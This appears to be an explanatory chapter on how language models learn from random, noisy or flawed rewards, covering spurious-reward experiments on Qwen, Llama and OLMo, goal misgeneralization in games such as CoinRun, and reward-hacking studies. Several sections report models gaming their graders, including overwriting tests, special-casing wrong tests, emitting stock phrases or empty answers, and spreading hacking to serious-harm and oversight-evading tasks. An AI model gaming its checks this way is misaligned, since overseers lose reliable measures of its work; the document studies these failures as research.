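Shao and colleagues trained the model for 300 steps on the same math problems with five different rewards. Every response received a reward of 1 or 0.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer the base model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | The base model's most common answer, on problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
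| Random | Any response, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Any response that puts an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, and rewarding wrong answers produced more than the coin flips. Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding wrong answers may help because many of them are close to the right ones, so much of the reasoning behind them is sound, and because a response has to state a clear answer to match any label, right or wrong.

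The gains were much smaller on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On the 2025 exam, which appeared after the model's training data had been collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI mostly stayed level or got worse with random and incorrect rewards, and the OLMo models made large gains only with correct rewards. On MATH-500, the effect of a random reward therefore varied greatly with the base model, although changing the reward made a modest difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

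### How coin flips move a model

The training algorithm was *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, 16 in this case, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A positive *advantage* $A_i$ makes the tokens of response $i$ more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If the coin flips reward only one response in a group of four, that response has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. Equal rewards give every response an advantage of zero, so a reward probability of zero leaves the model unchanged, as Shao and colleagues confirmed. Coin flips with reward probabilities from 0.001 to 0.7 all led to gains of 15 to 20 points.

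When rewards are random, subtracting the average reward makes the expected advantage zero for every response, whatever it contains. If 12 of the 16 responses are correct, a fair coin on average rewards six of them and penalizes the other six, so correct answers get no net push. The fact that most of the rewarded responses are correct therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help.

Random rewards still change the model, because the coin flips never balance exactly. On one step they may favor responses that use algebra, and on the next, responses that use code. If the model drifts far enough toward one habit, it rarely writes anything else, so later coin flips have few alternatives to reward. A habit can therefore take over by chance, but chance alone would make bad habits as likely to take over as good ones.

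Shao and colleagues proposed that a safeguard in the algorithm tips the balance. GRPO collects 1,024 responses at a time and uses them for eight updates. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses, so the algorithm tracks the ratio $R$ of each token's current probability to its original probability. It then maximizes

$$\min\big(R\,A,\;\operatorname{clip}(R,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

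where the clip function keeps $R$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Once $R$ exceeds 1.2, a positive advantage no longer raises the token's probability. Once $R$ falls below 0.8, a negative advantage no longer lowers it.

With random rewards, positive and negative advantages cancel on average as long as $R$ is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping removes the effect of positive advantages, so the average update lowers the token's probability. Below 0.8, it removes the effect of negative advantages, so the average update raises the probability. Clipping therefore pulls each token's probability back toward its original value.

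This downward push from clipping affects common and rare tokens differently. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, it begins when a token's probability rises to 1.2 times its starting value. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches that threshold at 0.024, while one that starts at 0.85 would need an impossible probability of 1.02. Only tokens that start above about 0.83 can never reach the threshold. Shao and colleagues argue that over many updates this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to write.

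Their experiments support the argument only in part. With clipping, the average token probability rose, and the model improved consistently across repeated runs. Without clipping, the model didn't improve on average, but some runs reached high accuracy by chance, so a gain doesn't require clipping. Other runs avoided clipping by changing the batch size. These runs were more stable and showed no gain, but they also made only an eighth as many updates, which may be why the model changed so little.

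### A habit that happens to help

Strengthening a model's habit improves accuracy only if the habit helps it answer correctly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6 percent. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 percentage points to overall accuracy, or roughly half of the actual gain.

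Shao and colleagues also encouraged code directly by making every response begin with a sentence announcing a Python solution. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 percent, which was most of the gain from training with coin-flip rewards. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. Meaningless placeholder text in the prompt also sometimes improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial score, so 49.4 percent probably understates what the model could do before training.

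The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate when it used code. It used code in 92.2 percent of its responses and was right in 39.9 percent of those, compared with 61.5 percent of its responses without code. Nearly all of its improvement came from problems where it switched from code to prose. Strengthening the model's most common behavior would have increased its use of code, so the rewards that produced this switch must have contained some information about which responses were better. Even the incorrect labels contained some, perhaps because they were close to the right answers.

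Writing code doesn't fully explain the gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correctly formatted responses only if they contained no Python, the gain disappeared. But the gain on MATH-500 remained when they applied the same restriction to a reward for incorrect answers. They suggest that training also strengthened other useful behaviors, such as avoiding repetition.

### Were the answers already in the model?

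The smaller gains on the 2025 AIME suggest another explanation: the model had seen the older problems before. In *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a test of this from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. The 2025 paper also describes training on newly generated calculation problems that no model could have memorized. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on these only with correct rewards. Training was unstable with random or incorrect rewards, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

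Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorized answers inside the model. They first measured *perplexity*, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the answers to MATH-500 problems fell, while the perplexity of the problems and answers together rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues conclude that training gave Qwen a shortcut from a familiar problem to its stored answer, but made it somewhat worse at modeling the rest of the text.

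They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, to find which layers were responsible for the improvement. Copying from layers 18 to 20 recovered much of the improvement, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. Amplifying or suppressing certain neurons in these layers raised or lowered performance on the problems that Yan and colleagues considered contaminated.

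These experiments show where the network changed more clearly than they show what changed. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, but a question the model solved by switching from prose to code would also meet that criterion. Llama is also a weak control for the copying experiment, because random and incorrect rewards had mostly failed to improve it, so there was little improvement to copy.

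Some evidence also suggests that the model does more than recall answers. Shao and colleagues report that it stayed accurate on familiar problems with changed numbers. On LiveMathBench, a set that Yan and colleagues consider free of leaks, they still found a small gain, and it came from the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this gain to better-organized responses. Memorization probably explains part of the large gain on MATH-500, but nobody has measured how much.

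### Do strong models simply suffer less?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both the clipping explanation and the idea that only contaminated models improve. (This is a different group from the one behind the coverage principle.) They derive an upper bound on how much clipping can contribute to an update, and conclude that the contribution is too small to teach the model anything useful. What clipping does, in their analysis, is lower the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible responses. A common approximation for the change in entropy after one update is

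$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y),\,A(y)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ before the update. Random advantages have no relationship to that probability, so the covariance is zero and the formula predicts no change. In their experiments entropy did change, which they explain by the clipping that the formula ignores. Lower entropy didn't guarantee higher accuracy, however, since a model can also become more certain of wrong answers.

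Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another model from Alibaba. Some of the models they tested were distilled, which may be one reason their results conflict with Shao and colleagues' results for Llama. They attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. An accurate model writes few wrong answers, so a reward assigned by coin flip rarely goes to one. This is a good reason to expect less damage in strong models, but it doesn't clearly explain why they would improve, because the coin flip penalizes right answers as often as it rewards them.

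Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this explanation by holding the responses fixed as well as the rewards. They used two versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The earlier version had finished its general training, mostly on web text. The later one had trained on 5 billion more tokens of selected material, including text for specific tasks. Each version wrote a set of responses to math problems, and Mao and colleagues then trained both versions on both sets, with identical coin flips. The table shows the results of 16 runs for each combination:

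| Who wrote the responses | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Accuracy in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of responses. Both learners had the same data and labels, so the difference must come from the learners themselves, that is, from their inductive bias. This comparison isolates inductive bias more cleanly than the experiments where each model writes its own responses.

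The run that reached 80 percent accounts for most of the average gain. The 16 runs gained 4.5 points on average, or 72 points in total, and that single run contributed 66.5 of them. The other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. The row in which the later version learned from its own responses is better evidence that random rewards can help a model that is ready for them, because the best run mattered much less there and the other 15 still gained about 12 points on average.

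Mao and colleagues also trained a still later version of the model, which started at 20.5 percent, on prompts that kept the instruction to solve a math problem but replaced the problem itself with random tokens. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5 percent on ordinary problems. When random tokens replaced the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. Memorization is an unlikely explanation here, because prompts without problems can't reinforce the stored answers to those problems. The instruction alone was apparently enough to make the model write in a way that training could strengthen.

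### Broad and narrow prompts

If so much depends on what the prompt brings out, the effect of random rewards should also depend on the mix of prompts. Clay and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of prompts, giving each response a random reward between 0 and 1. The model improved when they used 100 math problems. When they used 10,000 prompts from chatbot conversations, it barely improved on one math benchmark and got worse on another.

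They ran the same comparison on OLMo 3, starting from a version that had already trained on example responses. The narrow set again contained 100 math problems, and the broad one contained 10,000 prompts on mixed subjects. After about 400 steps on the narrow set, the results were:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 86% | about 32% |
| General knowledge | about 65% | 62% |
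| Following instructions | about 79% | 77% |

On the broad set, all three scores collapsed at about the same point in training, and entropy rose sharply. On the narrow set, entropy fell slightly.

Clay and colleagues conclude that training with random rewards causes general forgetting when the training set is broad, but makes a model's already likely outputs even more likely when the set is narrow. They argue that this second effect helps Qwen and harms OLMo because the two models tended to approach mathematics differently before the training.

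This explanation doesn't fit OLMo's drop in accuracy very well. The model was answering 86 percent of the grade-school problems correctly, so making its usual answers more likely should have kept accuracy high. The drop to 32 percent suggests that it drifted into a worse way of responding. The random rewards could have caused this by chance, just as they improved Qwen in some runs without clipping. The narrow prompts would then explain why the damage was mostly confined to mathematics, but not why it occurred.

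The experiment also changed two things at once, because the narrow set covered fewer subjects and repeated each prompt far more often. Shao and colleagues' runs suggest that repetition isn't essential for the gain in Qwen, since they used 19,200 problems (64 per step for 300 steps) from a large collection. Those were all math problems, so having a single subject may matter more than having few prompts. If clipping always lowers entropy, it can't explain the contrast between the two sets, because entropy rose on the broad one.

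### Errors without a direction

A coin flip is an extreme case of a grader that makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe less extreme cases with two error rates. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts, and $\rho^-$ the share of right responses that it rejects. If errors are otherwise random, a right response earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

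$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

A grader that accepts 10 percent of wrong responses and rejects 20 percent of right ones has $J=0.7$, so the reward still points in the right direction but at 70 percent of its normal strength. A grader that flips a coin has $J=0$, and one that reverses every reward has $J=-1$. The theory predicts slower learning when $J$ is positive, random drift when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative.

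Language models can learn from very noisy rewards as long as $J$ stays positive. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.85 percent when none were reversed. With the rewards reversed for half the questions, where $J$ is zero, it learned nothing.

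But $J$ alone doesn't determine the outcome. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent of the questions had reversed rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved in Shao and colleagues' experiments with $J$ at zero. The pattern of the errors also matters. Another model lost less than 2 points when up to 15 percent of groups had all their rewards reversed, but 3.0 to 4.7 points when 10 percent of individual rewards were reversed. Reversing a whole group gives the wrong training signal on one problem and leaves the others intact, whereas reversing individual rewards makes the comparison within many groups unreliable.

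### Errors that a model can exploit

Some grading errors depend on the response itself. For example, a grader might accept any response that contains a certain word. Training then consistently rewards that word, and the model can learn to produce it instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

Egashira and colleagues compared training with and without such loopholes on arithmetic problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model reached 85.6 percent accuracy with a sound grader. When the grader also accepted any response containing a particular word, accuracy ended at 0.6 percent. With a loophole tied to a stock opening phrase, it ended at 64.3 percent. When a loophole worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

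Training favors a trick that fools the grader when the trick works reliably enough to earn more on average than an honest attempt. Suppose the model solves 60 percent of the problems honestly, so an honest attempt earns an average of 0.6. A trick that always works earns 1, so training favors it. If the trick replaces the solution and works half the time, it earns only 0.5, and training favors honest attempts. Egashira and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the trick's advantage over other responses and how often the model used it at the start.

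An exploit, like a correct solution, needs some initial probability, but that probability can be low. Each exploit that earns an unusually high reward makes the next one more likely.

Shao and colleagues' work also shows the difference between random and systematic rewards. When they rewarded every response that mentioned Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code more than 99 percent of the time after 20 steps. Random rewards led it toward the same habit more gradually, and less reliably when clipping was off. A consistent reward can also lead a model away from its habits, which a random reward can do only by accident.

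Real graders have unintended loopholes. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that sometimes accepted responses containing only a stock phrase. A model trained against it eventually produced just that phrase in more than 94 percent of its outputs. Another judge sometimes accepted empty responses, and training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model had learned to write nothing. In a programming task where a model could alter its own evaluation, Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini eventually did so in 99.9 percent of its attempts and solved 1.2 percent of the problems. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported reward hacking in much larger reasoning models.

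Each of these models changed its behavior drastically because of what its grader accepted. With the same base model and prompts, a sound grader would have reinforced solutions instead of exploits. Data coverage determines whether the exploit is available, but it doesn't explain why the model came to prefer it to the ordinary answers it wrote far more often at the start.

Adding a few examples of an exploit to the training data can make it available to a model. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on tasks where the program could overwrite its tests. Two learned to do this, and their real performance stopped improving. The researchers then trained six models on another model's solutions, 1.2 percent of which exploited the tests, before starting reinforcement learning. Two of the six began exploiting the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.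 With so few models, two of six is not a clear increase over two of eight. The more noticeable difference is how much worse the affected models performed in the second experiment.

A systematic error in the reward does little harm if the model can't reproduce whatever triggers it. Some programming benchmarks have incomplete tests that accept wrong programs. In one set of experiments by Zhang and colleagues, these tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The error came from weak tests on particular problems, and the model couldn't learn a general way to write wrong programs that would pass the tests on other problems.

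### When the labels decide

Labels can shape a model's behavior only if the responses it samples receive different rewards and those differences depend on something the model can repeat, such as a correct method, a format or a trick. Coin flips give responses different rewards, but the differences don't depend on anything the model can repeat, so what they strengthen depends on chance, the algorithm and the model's existing habits.

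Even labels that meet both requirements may appear unimportant if almost any training would bring out a useful habit the model already has, as with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. On the newly generated calculation problems, where neither memory nor habit was enough, the same model needed correct rewards to improve steadily, and reversed rewards made it fail.

The hopping robot avoided this failure because pessimism kept it to behavior covered by its recorded data, even when the labels were reversed. A language model trained online can generate many wrong answers, and nothing like pessimism stops it from doing so when they earn more reward, so reversed labels can reinforce those answers.

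The influence of labels can also change during a model's training. Mao and colleagues gave successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 either correct or random rewards. Early checkpoints hardly improved with either. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. After the model began training on selected material, random rewards also produced large gains in some runs. Labels made the most difference in the middle stage, when the model could already write some useful responses but still needed the reward to pick them out.

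Models with the same accuracy before training can be at different stages. Two OLMo-2 versions started at 3.5 percent on synthetic arithmetic, but with correct rewards their best runs reached 8.5 and 55 percent. Measuring how much a reward contributes therefore requires training the same model with an uninformative reward as well. Shao and colleagues recommend doing this and repeating the test on several model families. Gupta and Joshi add that the benchmark should be newer than the model. These checks are especially important in this field because, of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family.

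## Correct labels that teach unintended goals

Correct labels can determine whether a language model solves problems or exploits its grader, but they may not determine what a trained system does in situations its training left out. A system can earn full reward throughout training for exactly the behavior its designers wanted, then pursue a different goal when circumstances change. This concerns values in the stronger sense of goals that carry over to new situations.

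### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so their layouts differ, but in training every level had its coin at the far right, next to a wall.

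The trained agent reached the coin reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but acts as if it were maximizing a different reward.

"Get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward on every training level, so both belong to the identified set. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ when the reward is $R$. Then

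$$V^{\text{coin}}(\pi;\theta)=V^{\text{end}}(\pi;\theta)$$

for every policy and every training level. More levels of the same kind could not separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, with the learner in the observer's position even though it receives the true reward at every step.

The set of goals that fit the training reward also includes "move right" and "go to the wall". To separate these, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times that it got there, which fits "move right" but not "go to the wall". The training algorithm also produces a second network, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to those values. The two networks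 therefore favored different things, and neither favored the coin, although both came from the same training run with a correct reward.

To tell whether an agent has a goal or just follows a habit, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of its recorded path, one in which a goal-directed agent pursues some reward and another in which a fixed rule produces the moves. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed when it went to the place where the target had been in training. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, which is easy when the goal must be one square of a grid and intractable for most real systems. The list also leaves out agents that minimize a reward instead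 of maximizing it, which Armstrong and Mindermann worried about.

### Colors and keys

Unlike the coin game, another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments had no obviously correct goal at test time. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials.

Nothing in the training data favors color over shape. A designer who wanted lines would have given the same labels as one who wanted yellow things, and the agent would have learned to pursue yellow things either way. It learned color rather than shape because of the inductive bias of the network and its training algorithm.

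An unintended goal doesn't have to match the reward exactly in training. In a third game, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and collecting all the keys while visiting chests along the way worked well. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless and fetching them delayed the reward. The agent collected them anyway before opening the last chest. Sometimes it then spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it had. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may learn to pursue keys because it encounters them more often than rewards.

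### How many varied levels are enough?

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at getting the coin in the test levels. More varied levels helped further.

An agent would lose very little reward by ignoring the coin on those levels, because it would still run into it fairly often by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that this happens on 55.50 percent of levels. An agent trained with the coin always at the end got it on 59.13 percent, and the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent that ignored the coin on 2 percent of levels would therefore lose at most 45 percent of the reward on those levels, or 0.9 percent of the total, which was apparently enough to change what the agent learned.

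Variation in training can also help well beyond the situations it covers. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. The rule "get the coin if it is in the rightmost fifth, and otherwise run to the end" would have fit the training levels equally well, but the agent's inductive bias favored the rule the designers intended.

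Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze, always placing it somewhere in a region around the upper right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going straight there did not always lead them to the cheese. The amount of variation needed to teach the intended goal may therefore depend on the environment.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the unintended goal falls short of the best true return by more than an amount $C$. On a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the true one. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing, returns lie between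 0 and 1, and training finds some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, that policy may be one that pursues the unintended goal everywhere. Such a policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the allowed $\varepsilon$.

If a share $\beta$ of the levels in deployment is distinguishing, the policy's shortfall in deployment can exceed $\beta C$. With $\alpha=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.02$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.5$, a policy that looks nearly perfect in training may fall short by more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows only that this is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of the theorem, and the coin experiment suggests that training can do better than the worst case.

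One remedy is to choose the policy whose worst-case regret across levels is smallest, which is called minimax regret. In practice, a second program designs levels to maximize the learner's regret. If the learner ignores the coin, regret is highest on levels where the coin is far from its usual place, so the second program produces more of them.

In theory, minimizing worst-case regret works for every mix of levels. A policy that sees the whole level could play each one optimally, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and therefore on average over any selection of levels. In experiments with grid mazes, regret-based methods were more robust than sampling levels at random, but they still sometimes produced the unintended goal.

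The guarantee requires that training can reach levels that distinguish the goals and that the reward is correct on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may be wrong in these rare cases. Coverage can separate two goals only if the labels differ between them. For example, if designers moved the coin but still rewarded the agent for reaching the end, the extra coverage would make the agent more likely to learn the wrong goal.

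### Honest solutions that taught cheating

Something similar can happen in a language model when every training example ends in the right answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave programming problems to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini along with some tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails that test. A program can pass it only by treating the tested input as a special case, which the researchers count as a hack.

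They first told the model to make sure its programs passed, even if that meant writing special cases. With this instruction, it hacked 28 percent of the time. They sampled ten responses per problem, discarded the hacks and kept 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning the model had written before it. Finally, they removed the instruction from the prompts and trained the model on those solutions. They call this *re-contextualization* because the model learns from a response in a different context from the one it was written in.

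On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, the same kind of training made the model hack less.

GPT-4o hacked more often after training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less often after the same training. But in every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it.

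The model's reasoning offers an explanation. It mentions test cases in half of the retained reasoning traces, states an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and points out that a test is wrong in 20 percent. In one trace, the model notices that a test gives 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. It considers adding a condition to get around this, but then writes a correct program.

For a language model, the reasoning $z$ and the answer $a$ are both part of the response to a prompt $x$, so

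$$\log\pi(z,a|x)=\log\pi(z|x)+\log\pi(a|x,z).$$

The filter checked only $a$, but training raises both terms. The model learns to answer honestly after thinking about the tests, and it also learns to think about them more often. These invented numbers show how the two effects can combine:

| | Reasoning mentions tests | Hacks if it does | Hacks if it doesn't | Hacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
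| Model that rarely hacks, before | 10% | 40% | 2% | 5.8% |
| After training | 50% | 20% | 1% | 10.5% |
| Model that often hacks, before | 90% | 60% | 2% | 54.2% |
| After training | 80% | 30% | 1% | 24.2% |

In the first model, training halves the hacking rate after each kind of reasoning, but the overall rate nearly doubles because the riskier kind becomes so common. The second model already reasoned about tests most of the time, so the honest answers have the larger effect. Readers of the post suggested a similar explanation for the difference between the models. This explanation fits the direction of each change, but nobody has measured the separate rates.

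A model that copied the 146 solutions perfectly, and used the same mix of approaches on new problems, would never hack. The increase in hacking therefore depends on how the model generalizes from a small set of examples. The model had already learned how to hack in earlier training. One reader guessed that much longer training on honest solutions would eventually reduce hacking below its original rate.

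### Three objections to the experiment

Training on purely honest solutions, with the instruction to pass the tests at any cost removed from the prompts, caused nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on purely dishonest solutions. This comparison is unequal because ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompts, so the model could learn to hack when told to. When the instruction was removed from both, dishonest solutions caused more hacking than honest ones. This imbalance doesn't affect the main result, which compares training on honest solutions with and without the instruction.

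A second possible explanation, that some hacks got through the filter, is unlikely. Another language model judged which solutions were honest, and it made mistakes, but the researchers read many of the solutions themselves, searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and identifying the hack didn't require a judge.

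The lack of an answers-only control is harder to dismiss. If suspicious reasoning causes the effect, training on the programs alone should remove most of it, and the researchers agreed that this would be a valuable test. Without it, we can't rule out that the programs themselves carry some trace of the instruction. In *subliminal learning*, a language model picks up a trait from text that another copy of the same model wrote, even when the text doesn't seem to express the trait. This might explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which was learning from its own writing. The results in the other models suggest that it isn't the whole explanation, although those models also come from OpenAI, and subliminal learning may sometimes work between related models.

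Azarbal and colleagues tested only this programming task and its multiple-choice version, and they say re-contextualization is almost certainly not why leading models exploit their graders today. They also note that, unlike in the coin game, their training and test problems came from the same source. The model's situation still changed, because it trained on reasoning that it would seldom have written without the instruction, and the filter had removed the cases in which such reasoning ended in a hack.

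### What does reward reinforce?

The experiment revived an argument that Alex Turner, one of the researchers, had made in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argued that during training, reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it, and that people misunderstand reward when they picture it as the thing a trained agent wants. For example, rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens the processes that recognize trash, look for it and put it away. The robot doesn't need to care about the reward, or even to represent it. Turner concludes that we can't tell what a trained agent values from its reward function, and that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

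Turner counts the perfect-labels result as evidence for this view. The view had led him to suggest that a model might learn the wrong lesson from correct outcomes if it reached them through the wrong reasoning, although he says his prediction was less precise than the result.

Some readers replied that this was already known, though the dispute is mostly about credit. People had worried well before 2022 about systems that earn high reward for the wrong reasons, and the first version of Langosco and colleagues' paper dates from 2021. Turner answers that many of those discussions assumed that a trained system tries to *maximize* its reward, while he expects only that it has earned a lot of reward. Another reader said many people could have predicted the result of his experiment once they heard the design, but credited him with thinking of it.

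Another reply is that the result doesn't support the stronger part of Turner's claim. The model's written reasoning is part of the text it is trained on, so training should make the model write that reasoning more often. Turner's claim is also that training strengthens the hidden computations that produced the text, and it may not. Training changes the network in whatever way most readily makes the same text more likely, which could involve a different computation. Suppose a routing program compares two travel times and correctly chooses the bridge. Training on that choice could strengthen the comparison, or it could teach the program to choose the bridge at that corner without comparing travel times. Azarbal and colleagues measured what their models wrote, so their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

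Researchers also disagree about how many systems the claim covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is clearly right about algorithms that plan using a reward function. Pessimistic value iteration, for example, computes the value of each action from the labels, so changing a label can directly change its plan. A language model trained by reinforcement learning is different because the reward only adjusts the network's weights and is usually absent when the model is used.

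Such a network could still learn to predict what a grader will reward and aim for that. In training, it would behave like a network that cares about doing the task well, as long as the grader made no exploitable mistakes. The identified set therefore includes both "do what the grader rewards" and "do the task". Turner's argument is a reason to doubt that training would produce the first goal, but the training rewards can't rule it out.

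### From minor harm to serious harm

A model can also learn a broader lesson than its examples contain. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training a model on tasks where it could exploit its grader with only minor harm. After training, the model successfully exploited the grader in 78 percent of tasks where doing so caused serious harm, up from 28 percent before training. In a related test, training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight from 23 to 50 percent.

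The examples fit both the rule "exploit the grader when little is at stake" and the rule "exploit the grader whenever possible". The models moved toward the broader rule, GPT-4.1 more than GPT-4.1-mini. The examples showed hacking as the thing to do, so their labels were not correct in the way that Azarbal and colleagues' were. All the tasks were also synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the behavior spread. The starting rate was already 28 percent, so training made an existing behavior more common.

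Training data can affect a behavior without containing an example of it. Anthropic trained models on invented documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One set described Anthropic's model Claude as never reward hacking and the other described it as often reward hacking. Training on these documents changed how often the models hacked. Counting the responses in a dataset therefore doesn't show everything a language model can learn from it.

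How broadly training generalizes also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. After training on some of the exploits, models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family used the others significantly more often only when the prompt explicitly asked for hacks. The tendency to hack generalized much more readily in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family. Since both families were given the same kind of data, the difference points to inductive bias.

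### When the learner produces its own data

In online training, the model's own behavior determines what the reward can reinforce. The expected update to a model with weights $w$ is

$$\sum_y \pi_w(y|x)\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(y|x),$$

where $A$ is the advantage. A response that the model never writes adds nothing to the sum.

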